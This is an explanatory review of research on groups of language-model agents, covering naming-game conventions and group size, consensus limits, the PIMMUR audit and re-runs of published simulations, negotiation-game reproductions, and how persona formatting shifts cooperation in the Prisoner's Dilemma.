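A reversal is possible because a model can treat two words differently once an agent has a history, as with Q and M. If agents drop "straight" after a mismatch more readily than they drop "gay", then "gay" can overtake "straight" even if it starts behind. In the standard mathematical version of the game, where an agent's bias doesn't depend on its memory, Flint and colleagues found amplification but neither of the other two effects.

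They call these effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean only that the group's choice differs from the single agent's preference. A group that settles on "African" has not expressed a view about Africans, since the prompt presents the word only as a move in a game.

### From three agents to a thousand

The effect of group size is clearest in GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African". The last column of the table, calculated separately, shows how far the first choices would typically stray from an even split if every agent tossed a fair coin.

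| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Typical deviation from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 29 percentage points |
| 10 | 72.0% | 16 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.6 |

In a group of three, the first two agents to meet may happen to match on "White". Two thirds of the group now remember "White" as a success, and the third agent will probably adopt it after failing to match with them. In a group of 1,000, the same lucky match affects only 0.2% of the agents. Hundreds of other pairs are matching at the same time, some on "White" and some on "African", so these chance matches mostly cancel out. This leaves the model's slight tendency to favour "African", which acts on every agent in the same direction.

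Groups of ten or a hundred fall in between. Some agree quickly because of early luck, and others stay mixed for a long time before the favoured word wins.

The number of agents therefore affects how informative each run is. Ten runs with three agents would probably produce both words, whereas with 100 agents there is about an 83% chance that all ten runs would end on "African".

### What happens without chance

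To work out what a very large group would do, Flint and colleagues use a mean-field equation, which ignores individual encounters and tracks only the share of agents in each memory state. A memory state is a complete list of what an agent and its partners said in the encounters it remembers. If $x_k$ is the share of agents in state $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j - x_k$$

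A randomly chosen agent is in state $i$ with probability $x_i$, its partner is in state $j$ with probability $x_j$, and their meeting leaves the first agent in state $k$ with probability $P_k(i,j)$. The sum over all possible meetings accounts for agents that arrive in state $k$, and the term $-x_k$ accounts for agents that leave it, since every encounter rewrites an agent's memory.

Nothing in the equation is random, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome. In a real group, the shares fluctuate around the path given by the equation, but the fluctuations shrink as the group grows.

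The equation also shows whether a convention would survive once everyone used it. Suppose all agents remember only "White" and a few then start to say "African". If the number of agents saying "African" shrinks, the "White" convention is stable, and if it grows, the convention is unstable. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Flint and colleagues calculated that both conventions are stable for GPT-4o. A large GPT-4o group that already used "White" would keep it, even though a large group starting with empty memories practically never adopts it. For Llama, "White" is unstable, so even unanimous use would not preserve it.

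The 100% in the table is thus specific to groups that start with empty memories. A different experiment shows that changing the starting point can reverse even a consistent result. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had 50 agents on Gemma 3 27B repeatedly choose between two opinions on how to classify gender, after seeing what all the others supported. They ran 25 simulations from each of seven starting splits. From an even split, the groups consistently moved towards the same opinion. When 70% of agents started with the other opinion, some groups ended on each side. When 90% did, virtually every group ended up with that other opinion.

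### Where chance stops mattering

Flint and colleagues define the critical group size as the size beyond which every group that reaches agreement picks the same word. It is two agents for Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White".

Some effects appear only above a certain group size. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" needs at least six agents, so tests with groups of five would have missed it. In an announcement by City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the team says that testing one group size isn't enough and that "you have to sweep the range".

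Two of Llama's word pairs, "less" and "more" and "old" and "young", break the pattern. Small groups agree on a convention for these pairs, but large ones often remain mixed. The mean-field equation explains this for "less" and "more", because neither convention is stable and a few agents that deviate from either one win others over. Small groups presumably still agree because a short streak of chance matches is enough to count as agreement. A run counts as agreement once 98% of the last $3N$ encounters were matches, where $N$ is the number of agents, so the criterion covers nine encounters in a group of three but 3,000 in a group of 1,000.

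Large groups also don't make different models agree. Given "her" and "his", groups on Qwen and Phi favour "her", and groups on GPT-4o and Llama favour "his", although single agents on all four models have nearly the same initial preference. A prediction based on a thousand large Qwen groups could therefore be very reliable for Qwen and still be wrong for GPT-4o. In groups of 24, Llama groups also pick the same word from each pair almost every time, while GPT-4o groups show only mild preferences.

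### Storing the model's answers

Flint and colleagues could simulate so many runs because they used the table of choice probabilities mentioned in the previous section instead of calling the model for every choice. A group of 1,000 needs at least 3,000 encounters, or 6,000 choices, to reach agreement, so a thousand runs would have taken at least six million calls without the table.

But the model can only face a limited number of situations. In each encounter, the agent said one of two words and its partner said one of two, which makes four combinations. An agent remembers between zero and five encounters, so the number of memory states is

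$$4^0 + 4^1 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = \frac{4^6 - 1}{3} = 1{,}365$$

The researchers therefore needed only 1,365 entries for each model and word pair. During a simulation, the program draws each agent's next word using the probability stored for that agent's memory, so adding runs or agents takes almost no extra computation.

The researchers checked the table of stored probabilities in two ways. For Phi, with memories of three encounters, they collected 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states. The answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities in four states, and about three would be expected to differ by chance. The researchers also ran live groups of several sizes for three combinations of model and word pair, with 20 or 50 runs per size, and the results closely matched the simulations. The largest groups are too expensive to run live, so the results for them depend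 on the table being right.

This method stops working when there are too many possible memories. With ten remembered encounters there are about 1.4 million states, and with five encounters and ten possible names there are about 10 billion. In a long free conversation, an agent's memory is whatever text others have written, so almost every memory is new and has no earlier answer to look up. When Flint and colleagues let agents add a short reason for each choice, they had to return to live model calls, which limited them to fewer group sizes and fewer runs. Larger groups still developed stronger preferences, but the team has not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

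A fitted formula can replace the table when there are too many states to list. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, asked DeepSeek for a few thousand decisions, fitted a formula with at most twelve parameters to them, and used it to simulate the society. One set of 3,000 decisions cost $0.44. The approximation works best when all agents react to the same figure, such as an inflation rate, because the errors then average out as the group grows. When agents react mainly to their own neighbours or community, a formula for the average agent can stay wrong however large the group is. Long memories also make approximation harder, so a long conversation among friends has both problems. In Itkin's tests, earlier exchanges had 47% as much influence on DeepSeek's attitudes as the current one.

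### When larger groups fail to agree

In the naming game, an agent's prompt stays the same length however many agents there are. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a task in which the prompt grows with the group. Each agent sees a list of all the others with their opinions, labelled only with meaningless letters, and chooses which opinion to support. If $m$ is the lead of the first opinion, from −1 when nobody supports it to 1 when everybody does, the probability of choosing it is roughly

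$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At zero they choose at random, and as it rises they side more reliably with even a narrow majority. For most models, $\beta$ fell as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could no longer reach full agreement in a reasonable time beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They call this limit the critical group size, a term Flint and colleagues use for the size at which the outcome becomes certain.

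Part of this limit comes from requiring unanimity. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, which is fewer than one only if

$$\beta > \frac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues use this threshold. It rises from 1.7 for 30 agents to 3.5 for 1,000, so a large enough group would fail to reach it even if $\beta$ never fell.

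Itkin repeated the measurement with six models and a looser threshold, $\beta = 1$, above which a lasting majority forms even if some agents dissent. GPT-4o's limit was about 900 agents, compared with 80 in the earlier measurement. Itkin warns against comparing the exact figures because the measurements differed in more than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek showed no limit.

GPT-4o's limit also disappeared when Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt. He concludes that the model misreads long lists. The model apparently can read them, but doesn't do so reliably when the prompt asks which opinion to support. GPT-4o could identify the more common opinion in a long list when that was the only question, and De Marzo and colleagues had likewise found little decline in plain counting tasks. Either way, a line of code that counts the opinions would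 fix the problem.

Success also requires unanimity in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026). The agents proposed whole numbers between 0 and 50, explained their proposals to each other, and had 50 rounds to agree on one of the initial numbers. They had no reason to prefer any particular number. With two small Qwen3 models, groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Larger groups could succeed less often even if each agent behaved the same way. If each agent independently ended up on the common number 95% of the time, four agents would all agree in 81% of runs and sixteen in only 44%.

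Larger groups can also reach unanimity more often. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed agents in a network where each saw only its neighbours' colours. Every agent earned money if the whole network chose the same colour, but half earned slightly more for red and half for blue. The table shows how many of 30 runs ended in agreement for the three open-weight models that reached it at least once in this comparison.

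| Model | Messages to everyone, 20 agents | Messages to everyone, 36 agents | No messages, 20 agents | No messages, 36 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 10 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

When Mistral or Qwen agents could message everyone, the larger groups agreed far more often than the smaller ones. Without messages, the smaller groups agreed slightly more often, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Whether larger groups agree more or less often can therefore depend on who can talk to whom.

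The shape of the network can matter more than its size. With 36 agents and no messages, the much newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 28 of 30 runs when the network had a few well-connected hubs, but never when the agents formed nine tight clusters of four. Most agents follow their neighbours, so those in a cluster that has settled on red have little reason to change. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and Tönshoff, 2025), a benchmark where agents also have to coordinate across a network, leading models of the time did well in small networks and worse as the networks grew towards 100 agents.

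In social dilemmas, adding agents can change how much each one stands to gain. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested groups of up to 256 agents by having models write their strategies once, as short programs, so that running the games needed no model calls. In its public goods game, an agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a pot that is doubled and shared equally. An agent that contributes its unit gets back $2/n$ of it in a group of $n$, so it loses half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 units in a group of 64.

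This helps explain why selfish strategies took over in the larger groups when agents copied successful peers. It also means the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from that of incentives. Multiplying the pot by 32 instead of 2 in a group of 64 would keep the private cost of contributing a unit at half a unit. But the group's net gain from each contributed unit would then be 31 units instead of one, so the two games would still differ in more than group size.

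## Published experiments re-run with different instructions and interaction

Researchers can also test a published result by changing the agents' instructions or how the agents learn about each other. *The PIMMUR Principles*, in its September 2026 version, describes five experiments re-run this way. Four results became weaker and one survived. Two other teams reproduced a negotiation game, and one found that a single agent could often reach a deal without hearing from the other five parties.

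### Six criteria for simulated people

PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria, which apply to studies that use language-model agents as stand-ins for people.

| Criterion | What it requires | A design that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have a background, values, a personality or a role | Identical agents with different names |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents actually do | A prompt that claims ten others chose A, when there are no others |
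| Memory | Agents carry something over from one round to the next | Each agent acts only once |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected behaviour | An instruction to show a particular bias |
| Unawareness | A model can't tell from the prompt which experiment it is in | A well-known game in its textbook form |
| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with data on people | A comparison with a mathematical model only |

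The criteria don't apply to studies that only examine how a group of AI agents behaves, such as whether they will conserve a fishery. But Minimal-Control still matters for any claim of emergence, and Unawareness still matters because agents that recognise a famous experiment may behave differently in situations that don't resemble it.

None of the six criteria is about repeating runs. In the team's pilot review of 39 papers, only four met all the criteria, including the Smallville paper, which was based on a single run.

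### An audit with language models as judges

The team searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026. Three language models screened the 2,575 records, which left 350 papers containing 576 studies. Of these, 91.1% failed at least one criterion.

This sounds worse than it is, because six criteria give a study six chances to fail. If a study had a two-in-three chance of passing each one independently, the probability of failing at least one would be

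$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.91$$

So a field in which most studies meet most of the criteria could produce the same headline result. However, the team excluded details that papers didn't report, and suspects that studies with missing details were more likely to fail the criteria.

For Minimal-Control, six language models read each study's prompts and aim, and flagged the study if they found anything that might steer agents towards the expected behaviour. A study failed if at least three of the six flagged it. On average the models flagged 50.6% of studies, but Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72%, so the verdicts depend heavily on which models are used.

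The team compared these judgments with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. If two judges agree in a share $p_o$ of cases and would agree in a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The six models' kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.49. If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means model and human agreed in about three out of four cases. The models were stricter than the humans, partly because they classified ordinary personality traits as steering. Agreement was much higher on which papers belonged in the review, where the models' majority vote matched the human decision on 97 of 100 records, a kappa of 0.91.

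A January 2026 version of the audit covered 42 papers and used older models. It found steering in 65.3% of prompts and recognition of the experiment in 47.6% of cases. In September the figures were 50.6% and 65.2%, respectively. The papers and judges differed between the two versions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that both problems are common.

### Recognising an experiment and acting on it

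To test Unawareness, the team gave six recent models the prompts from each study, told them to forget the instructions and asked which social phenomenon the researchers were studying. To count as recognition, an answer had to name the phenomenon and describe how it works. Three language models marked the answers and judged that the six models had recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases.

The models recognised 84% of studies on conformity but 25% of those on open-ended societies like Smallville, although that category has only ten studies. Agents in an open world can do many different things, which makes it harder to guess what the researchers want to see.

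As in the naming-game dispute, showing that agents recognise an experiment doesn't prove that they act on that knowledge. The models in this test were also much newer than many of those in the original studies, so GPT-5.6 Terra may recognise a set-up that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

An experiment on friendship provides direct evidence. When its agents decided whom to like, they frequently cited the theory that the experiment was testing. The psychologist Fritz Heider published that theory in 1946, so a model trained only on earlier text could not cite it. The team suggests several existing models of this kind for future studies, including Talkie-13B, a "vintage" model built to know only the world up to 1930. Such models could provide the test that the naming-game dispute lacks, at least for experiments devised after the models' cutoff dates.

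### Five experiments and what changed

The team chose experiments that had complete public code, violated either Minimal-Control or Unawareness, and were claimed to resemble human behaviour. These experiments are not a random sample, so the results can't be generalized to the whole field. The re-runs also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini.

| Experiment | What the team changed | What happened |
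|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Telephone game | Removed the words "as accurately as possible" | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Friends and enemies | Agents had to infer who liked whom | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Herding | Agents talked to their peers instead of reading a list of their answers | Agents gave in to the group less often |
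| Network growth | Newcomers met the members instead of reading how many friends each had | Ties remained very unevenly spread |

Under the six criteria, some of these five phenomena weakened, but none disappeared or reversed. The paper's discussion nonetheless says that emergent phenomena "frequently evaporate or reverse" under those criteria.

### Removing one instruction

In the 2024 fake-news experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, two of thirty agents start with a false story. In each of twenty rounds, every agent talks to three others, reflects on what it has heard and decides whether to believe the story. The original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should too.

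The PIMMUR team ran six stories three times each, with and without this instruction. Removing it lowered the final share of believers by 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1), about two fifths of the share in the original version. The team writes that the convergence of beliefs "largely collapsed", but a third of the agents still believed false stories at the end.

The paper's statistics contain a mistake. It gives a P-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the instruction had no effect) of 0.011, but the reported test statistic, $t = 4.35$ with 17 degrees of freedom, implies about 0.0004. Treating the two sets of 18 runs as unrelated, instead of pairing them, gives the printed value and a wider interval, from about 6 to 41 points. Believers become rarer on either calculation, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain, especially since the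 18 runs cover only six stories.

It isn't obvious why an instruction to favour existing beliefs made agents more gullible, since nearly all of them start out not believing the story. Agents with the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and then endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. Perhaps the mention of human bias prompted the instructed agents to play a credulous person. When the team asked for the opposite bias, the outcome was closer to the version with no instruction than to the original.

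In the telephone game from a 2025 paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, fifteen agents pass a message along a chain, each rewording it. The original prompt asked them to do this "as accurately as possible". The PIMMUR team ran 100 chains with that phrase and 100 without it. Without the phrase, similarity to the starting text fell by an extra 0.011 per retelling, or about 0.16 over the whole chain, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Here the test statistic ($z = 4.165$) does fit the reported P-value of less than 0.0001.

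Agents were more accurate when the prompt asked for accuracy, which is not very surprising. The result does show that the original experiment partly measured whether agents followed that request. But a researcher might reasonably make the same request of people, so it's debatable whether the original was flawed.

The team also ran 100 chains in which the prompt asked for the message "as inaccurately as possible", and found no statistically significant difference from chains without that request. This is weak evidence that the two versions behave alike, because the estimated difference was 0.044 and its standard error implies an interval from about −0.005 to 0.093, which includes both no difference and a fairly large one.

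### Replacing stated facts with conversation

The other three re-runs changed how agents find things out. The friendship experiment tests Heider's balance theory, the idea that groups of three tend to resolve certain tensions. If Ana likes both Ben and Chen but they hate each other, Ana is under pressure to take sides. A group is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced.

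In the original experiment (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), the prompt gave Ana her opinion of Ben, Ben's opinion of Chen and her opinion of Chen, then asked whether her new opinion of Ben would be positive or negative. In the re-run, agents with different personalities talk to each other and then describe the others in their own words, and a program classifies each description as positive or negative. The team ran all 64 possible starting patterns ten times in each version. The share of balanced groups was 26.3 points lower in the re-run, with an interval from 21.0 to 31.6, and this time the interval and the test statistic are consistent.

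The team writes that balance "vanishes", but a rate of 34.4% may still be far above chance. Three agents hold six opinions of each other, each positive or negative, which gives 64 possible patterns. If friendships and enmities have to be mutual, only 5 of these patterns are balanced, so random opinions would produce balance about 8% of the time. The remaining balance could come from friendliness, because a group in which everyone likes everyone is also balanced. In the re-run, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

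In the herding experiment (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), an agent answers a multiple-choice question after reading a list of other agents' answers. In the re-run, the agent first has a short conversation with peers that the team told to favour a particular answer. Over 2,152 questions, the odds of switching to the group's answer were 1.54 times as high with the list as with the conversation. For example, if 40% of agents switched after a conversation, about 51% would switch after reading the list.

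The difference is moderate, and the paper gives no uncertainty interval for it. The team ran this experiment only once, reasoning that it already contained many questions. More than 90% of the questions were about everyday social situations and the rest were difficult science questions, so the combined figure mostly reflects performance on the social questions.

In the network experiment (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023), agents join one at a time and each befriends up to three existing members. If newcomers prefer members who already have many friends, the popular become more popular, and a few end up with an enormous number of ties. The share of agents with $k$ ties then falls roughly as

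$$P(k) \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more agents with very many ties. The original prompt listed how many friends each member had. In the re-run, every newcomer chats with every existing member, writes down a one-sentence impression of each, and chooses friends from these impressions. A network of 300 agents requires 44,850 such conversations. The original 2,500 agents would have required more than three million, so the team settled for the smaller network and ran it five times.

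The estimate of $\alpha$ was 1.90 with the original design and 2.13 with the new one. The interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.84, so the shape may have changed noticeably, but a few agents collected very many ties in both versions. The mechanism must have changed, because newcomers in the re-run never saw how many friends anyone had and so can't have been following those numbers. They may have chosen agents who made a good impression on everybody.

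### The same experiment or a new question

The fake-news and telephone re-runs delete one sentence and leave the rest of the experiment intact, so they are straightforward robustness tests. The friendship and herding re-runs are harder to interpret because their agents have less information. In the original friendship experiment, Ana knows that Ben and Chen are enemies. In the re-run she has to work it out, and if she gets it wrong she has no reason to take sides. The lower share of balanced groups could therefore mean that agents don't care about balance, or only that they didn't know who disliked whom.

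The team argues that people also have to infer such things, which would make the new design a better test of a claim about human groups. That's partly true, but people often tell each other directly whom they dislike.

The team also has two kinds of evidence that its results don't come from incidental features of the new prompts. The first is a paraphrase control. For two of the experiments, the team reworded the prompts about as much as the redesign had, but kept their meaning. In the fake-news experiment, removing the bias instruction still lowered the share of believers by 16.1 points, with an interval from 8.2 to 24.1. (The P-value for this comparison has the same mistake as the first one.) The network result also held after rewording.

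In the second, an ablation, the team introduced the changes to the friendship experiment in stages. Letting agents interact and describe each other freely made almost no difference. Giving them varied personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and hiding the relationships lowered it by 26. It's unclear whether the 26-point drop is the effect of hiding the relationships alone or of all the changes together, but hiding them must have contributed at least 12 points.

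The first stage also answers the objection that errors in classifying opinions could have reduced the share of balanced groups. The version with free descriptions presumably used the same program to classify them, and its result barely changed. If that program misclassified one opinion in ten, it would get all six right only 53% of the time, which alone could reduce the share of balanced groups from 60.7% to about a third.

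The ablation hides the relationships, which removes the clue that gives the theory away but also the facts that Ana needs to take sides. An experimenter could separate these two effects by giving her the facts in ordinary language, for instance that Ben didn't invite Chen to his wedding. If balance returned even though the models no longer recognised the theory, its absence in the re-run was probably due to missing information. Until someone does this, the friendship re-run is better described as a new experiment on a related question than as a failed replication.

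### A negotiation that may not need the other parties

Researchers can also test a group result by removing the group. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) proposed a set of negotiation games to evaluate how well models communicate and make decisions in groups. In the main game, six parties negotiate over a new sports complex. They must settle five issues, such as whether to build on land or water, which combine into 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of proposals, the developer, SportCo, proposes a final deal. The deal passes if at least five parties get their minimum, including SportCo and one other party with a veto.

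García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, added a version in which SportCo receives no messages. It reads the public rules, reasons for six rounds and proposes a deal. They ran this version with a full prompt and a shorter one that omits some of the reasoning steps, and also with greedy agents.

| Model and prompt | Deals with six agents | Deals with SportCo alone |
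|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, short prompt | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini, full prompt | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini, greedy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, short prompt | 6 of 10 | Every time |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, full prompt | 10 of 10 | Every time |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, greedy | 3 of 10 | Never |

With the short prompt, GPT-4o mini did as well alone as in a group. When it had to propose a deal after one round of thought, it succeeded in nine out of ten runs. The lone Qwen agent always gave the same answer, so the repeated runs behind each of its entries count as one result.

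García and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the game doesn't measure communication or negotiation. With the full prompt, GPT-4o mini reached more deals in a group than alone, as did the greedy Qwen agents. With only ten runs, either difference could be due to chance, but ten runs are also too few to show that a lone agent is just as good. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

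A lone agent could succeed because the public rules reveal most of what it needs. SportCo can guess that the Environmental League will oppose permanent damage and that the party called "Other cities" wants compensation, and then pick options in the middle. The program counts each of the other parties as agreeing whenever the deal meets its minimum, without a vote, so they can affect the outcome only by persuading SportCo. In the fishery, by contrast, each agent controls its own catch.

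An experimenter could make communication necessary by shuffling the secret scores among the parties, so that agents could no longer infer a party's preferences from its name. If six agents then clearly outperformed one, their success would have to depend on what they told each other.

Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) show in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* that the parties can also reach deals without language. Their simplest version uses no language model. Each party in turn goes through the issues in random order and improves the current deal for itself until it reaches its minimum score. This produced deals acceptable to all six parties in 47% of attempts at the main game, compared with 33% for GPT-4 in the original study. The rule also beat GPT-4 on this measure in the three other games, though by only one percentage point in one.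 It has an advantage over a lone SportCo because every party consults its own secret scores.

The same team found that a model's success in one game doesn't reliably predict its success in another. In 20 runs of each game, Mistral Small succeeded 80% of the time in the main game, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini. In Game 3, Mistral Small never reached a deal, while GPT-4o mini again succeeded in 55% of runs. The first gap could be due to chance, but the second is far too large. Ranking models therefore requires several games as well as many runs.

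Pollo and colleagues also repeated the original tests of greedy behaviour. When the prompts told every agent to be greedy, Qwen 2.5 72B's success rate fell from 85% to 15%, much as GPT-4's had fallen from 81% to 26%, but GPT-4o mini's fell only from 55% to 50%. In the original study, GPT-4 reached fewer deals when only the Environmental League was greedy, whereas both newly tested models reached more. The team nevertheless considers the claim that greed harms the group confirmed.

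Both reproductions also found faults in the original software. If a model omitted a formatting tag, the program sent the model's private reasoning to all the other parties, and the researchers' measure could count this as an agent leaking secrets. This fault caused most of the recorded leaks in Pollo and colleagues' runs. García and colleagues found that the original code shuffled the order of turns without fixing a seed, so nobody could replay the published runs exactly.

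The two reproductions disagree even on how many of the 720 deals in the main game are acceptable, a count that takes only arithmetic and no language model. García and colleagues count 77, and Pollo and colleagues count 55. The most likely reason is a line in the original evaluation code that lowers SportCo's minimum by ten points. Pollo and colleagues removed this allowance, which makes fewer deals acceptable.

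## How the wording of an agent's description changes cooperation

Changing the layout of a persona is milder than removing an instruction, as in the fake-news re-run, because it doesn't change what researchers ask of their agents. Yet in May 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that a new layout for the same persona produced a 76-point gap in cooperation on GPT-5.2, compared with only 1 point on a DeepSeek model. In October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with exact figures for four models.

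### One persona in three layouts

Two agents running on the same model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

The persona is a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in its opponent and tries to gain an advantage. Ye and colleagues wrote it as two sentences of prose, as a bullet list and as a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times. In other runs they kept the prose persona and changed how the prompt described the game or displayed the history of play.

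The table shows changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Largest gap between game descriptions | Largest gap between history formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | (−1.2) | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | (2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | (9.0) | (13.8) |
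| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | (1.0) |

With GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% with prose to 23.0% with bullets. Bullets lowered cooperation on all four models, but the size of the drop varied so much that one model's result is little help in predicting the size of another's.

The three versions differ in wording. The prose mentions "staying competitive" in passing, while the list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". That line may have affected Gemini, whose behavior changed similarly with the list and the table. But the line alone can't explain GPT-5.2's drop in cooperation, because the table also contains it and GPT-5.2 agents with the table cooperated 97% of the time.

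Cooperation also varied between the runs behind the 23% average. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop is 62.0 to 88.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. So some pairs with the bullet list probably cooperated in most rounds and others in almost none.

Such large effects were unusual. Of the October paper's 48 comparisons of cooperation between pairs of agents, 29 show a difference below 5 points. Only six show a difference above 20 points, and all six are between persona layouts.

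### Describing the game and its history differently

Ye and colleagues described the same payoffs in three ways. The standard version labeled the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect", the moral version offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, and the third described the choice in terms of risk. Moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and DeepSeek's by 2.2. Claude's barely changed, and Gemini's fell by 9.0 points, though that drop could be due to chance. Risk wording raised Claude's cooperation by 3.3 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 6.7, and both changes were statistically significant. Neither wording changed cooperation in the same direction across all the models.

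A further effect is visible only across experiments. If moral language added 19.3 points on GPT-5.2, cooperation under the standard description can't have exceeded 80.7%. Yet the same prose persona produced 98.2% cooperation in the layout experiment, which also called the game a Prisoner's Dilemma and used the same labels. The two prompts describe the game in slightly different sentences, and one adds a reminder to maximise total points. These differences may account for the gap of at least 17 points, which the researchers didn't set out to test.

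The history of play appeared either as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. This choice of format mattered least, and only GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference. Gemini's largest gap was more than twice as big as GPT-5.2's but not significant, because Gemini's runs varied more. Thirty runs could easily have missed a real effect in Gemini.

### Why testing a single agent can mislead

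Testing each layout on one agent playing against a scripted opponent would take less compute, but on GPT-5.2 it would have identified the wrong layout as having the larger effect. Switching from prose to the table changed cooperation by an average of 59 points against four scripted opponents, compared with 1 point between two GPT-5.2 agents. Switching from prose to bullets changed it by 27 points against the scripts and 75 between agents.

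Against the script that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with prose, according to the May paper. The only possible payoffs against this script are 3 and 5, so the agents with the table must have defected in every round and those with prose in none. But when two agents both had the same ruthless persona in table form, they cooperated almost perfectly with each other.

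Ye and colleagues attribute such differences to interaction, which can amplify or weaken the effect of a layout. But the prompts also differ, since agents facing a script read that their opponent "follows a fixed external policy", while paired agents read that the other player is also a model with the same prompt. An agent might reasonably exploit a script but cooperate with a model that has the same prompt. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same description of their opponent in both settings.

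In the naming game, too, a model's direct answers can fail to predict how groups behave. Downes and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it would choose after particular histories, then ran whole groups. When the prompt addressed the model as a player, its answers to the histories used to identify the stronger name favoured Q, but all 20 groups settled on M. The seven histories they sampled may have been too few, since Flint and colleagues' full table did predict group behaviour.

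Counting individual choices can also miss the change entirely. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, give an example with two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random. In the next round, the first player repeats its choice, and the second either copies the first or does the opposite. Each player still chooses 1 half the time, but their choices always match if the second player copies and never match if it does the opposite.

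### A precise answer to one wording

If a researcher tested only the bullet list, with a standard deviation of 35 points between runs, the standard error of the average would be about 6 points for 30 runs and about 0.6 for 3,000. The longer study would give a very precise estimate of 23%, but a colleague using prose would get 98%. Each estimate would be accurate only for its own prompt, not for GPT-5.2 agents in general.

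If a researcher instead samples $W$ wordings and runs each $n$ times, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Wn}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs of one wording. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. GPT-5.2's three layouts have a $\sigma_w$ of about 43 points. If $\sigma_r$ is 35 for all of them, thirty runs of one layout have a typical error of 44 points as an estimate for layouts in general. Ten runs of each of three layouts cost the same and have a typical error of 26.

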